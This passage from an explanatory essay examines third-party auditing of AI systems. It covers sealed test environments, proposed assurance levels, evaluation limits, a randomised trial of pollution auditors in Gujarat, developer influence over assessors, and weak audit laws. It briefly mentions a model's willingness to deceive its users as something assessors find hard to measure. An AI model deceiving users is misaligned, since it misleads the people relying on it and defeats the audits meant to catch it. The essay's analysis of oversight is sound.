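Suppliers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since leaking a model or private training data could do great harm. One technical compromise is to let the auditor run tests in a sealed computing environment that neither side can copy from. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that private companies also control most of the computing power that auditing requires, so outside auditors may have to rely on the companies they audit for it.

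Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies shouldn't audit themselves, and that publishing more information isn't enough for calibrated trust, because readers can't verify what a company chooses to publish. They want auditors to have deep but secure access to information that isn't public. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Such labels would help customers distinguish an audit that spent a week on documents from one that spent a year examining the model.

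Good access doesn't help an auditor much if the test is bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most. An auditor who tested the contract chatbot only on simple contracts could truthfully report an error rate of about 0.5% and still badly mislead a customer whose contracts have amendments.

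Desai therefore argues that reports should state their scope, their limits and what the assessor left out. A report also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. One new American service for AI agents includes quarterly retesting, which helps, but a change could still go unnoticed for up to three months. The deployer has to monitor the tool between audits, as a screening programme would.

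### Who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of an alternative with 473 factories.

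About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements put the real share at 59%. So out of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit. Many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit.

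Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest people. The state already required audit teams to have technical qualifications, which weakens the case for the UK's plan to start with professional certificates.

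The factories also polluted less. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

AI developers also usually choose and pay their assessors, so an assessor who hopes for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in that position. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors and handle their funding, similar to Gujarat's central pool.

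Other parts of the trial transfer less well. Engineers could catch a false report by measuring the same chimney again, and the law set a numerical limit. No such limit has been agreed for how willing a model may be to deceive its users, so a different result from a second assessor doesn't necessarily show that the first one cheated. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories and many audit firms than with six companies and a handful of capable evaluators, some of whom have already worked for the company they would have to assess. Because the trial introduced its changes as a package, it can't show how much central payment would help without the repeat measurements.

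The lesson applies best to narrow tools. For example, a regulator or trade association could charge every supplier of contract-reading software a fee, use the money to pay randomly assigned testers, and have a second tester repeat a tenth of the work with fresh contracts. Repeat tests and central payment would probably still help for the largest models, but nobody has run a comparable trial.

### Depending on the developer's goodwill

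Needing early access to a developer's models can compromise an assessor even if the developer doesn't pay it, because the developer can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence. Such a loss could put an organisation out of business if its main work is testing unreleased models.

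Outside assessors sometimes supply expertise or extra staff for a developer's own testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This work can make a model safer, but it isn't meant as an independent check. A developer's statement that it worked with outside experts therefore doesn't tell customers that those experts verified its claims.

Assessors also depend on the developer's employees, who know which questions to ask. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides of an October 2026 dispute at OpenAI over such contact between employees and assessors. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The company maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or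 speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

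Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. Whichever is right, other employees may be cautious and tell evaluators very little if they don't know what they're allowed to share.

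A written agreement could remove much of this uncertainty by listing the information an evaluator is entitled to, naming the staff who may answer questions, and protecting them when they do. The UK consortium's work on what information assessors need might serve as a model for such agreements.

### Advocates who sell audits

Many of the people who call for more auditing would benefit from it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. BCS, the British professional body for computing, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, BCS writes that its recommendations "feature throughout" the roadmap. It now chairs the consortium and already sells AI qualifications. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, both of which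 evaluate developers' models.

They may still be right, since people who do audits know most about how audits fail, and anyone can confirm Desai's main point by reading the Accord. Their remedies call for more caution, because accredited firms gain when customers insist on accreditation, and bodies that award certificates gain when assessors need them. In Gujarat, neither accreditation nor certificates would have solved the main problem, which was that the factory paid the auditor.

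The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* addresses trust in the assessors. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaigners, is studying how markets, regulation and incentives could reward thorough assurance rather than what it calls "performative compliance". Its working group includes people from Microsoft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the UK department that wrote the roadmap. The group has a good range of experience, but its membership also shows how small the field is, since the people who design the rules for assessors often work with the companies that the assessors will have to judge.

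### Information and accountability

Critics often say that audits produce information but not accountability. Accountability also requires someone who can judge the company and impose consequences, and an auditor usually can't do either. As Zuckerberg describes the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but their main duty is to the company and its shareholders. People harmed by the model have no part in the process.

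New York City's law on hiring software shows how little a legal duty to audit can achieve. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

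Gujarat is the counterexample. The auditors there had no power over the factories, but they reported to a regulator that did, and pollution fell when their reports became accurate. An audit can therefore help hold a company accountable if its report reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

In another way the criticism is too generous, because it assumes that an audit at least produces information. Under Gujarat's old system, most of the passes were false. Audit reports became informative only after someone started checking the auditors' work and paying them for accuracy. Auditors therefore have to be held accountable before their audits can help hold anyone else accountable.

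Customers can sometimes impose the consequences without a regulator. techUK reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance, insurers take it into account, and purchasers are starting to require good AI governance in their contracts. This works only for buyers with enough bargaining power to see the auditor's full report and walk away if they don't like it. A hospital group may have that power, but a job applicant or a patient does not.

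A small firm could still get some of the benefit from a standard contract. Suppose the chatbot's supplier promised its customers a refund if a yearly independent test on 750 fresh contracts found more than 25 errors. A chatbot that misreads 2% of contracts would fail this test less than 1% of the time, while one that misreads 5% would fail about 98% of the time. The office manager wouldn't have to test anything, and the supplier would lose money if its claim was badly wrong. But a refund of the chatbot's price wouldn't cover a missed deadline that costs $10,000, so the manager would still have good reason to open the contract and read the clause.
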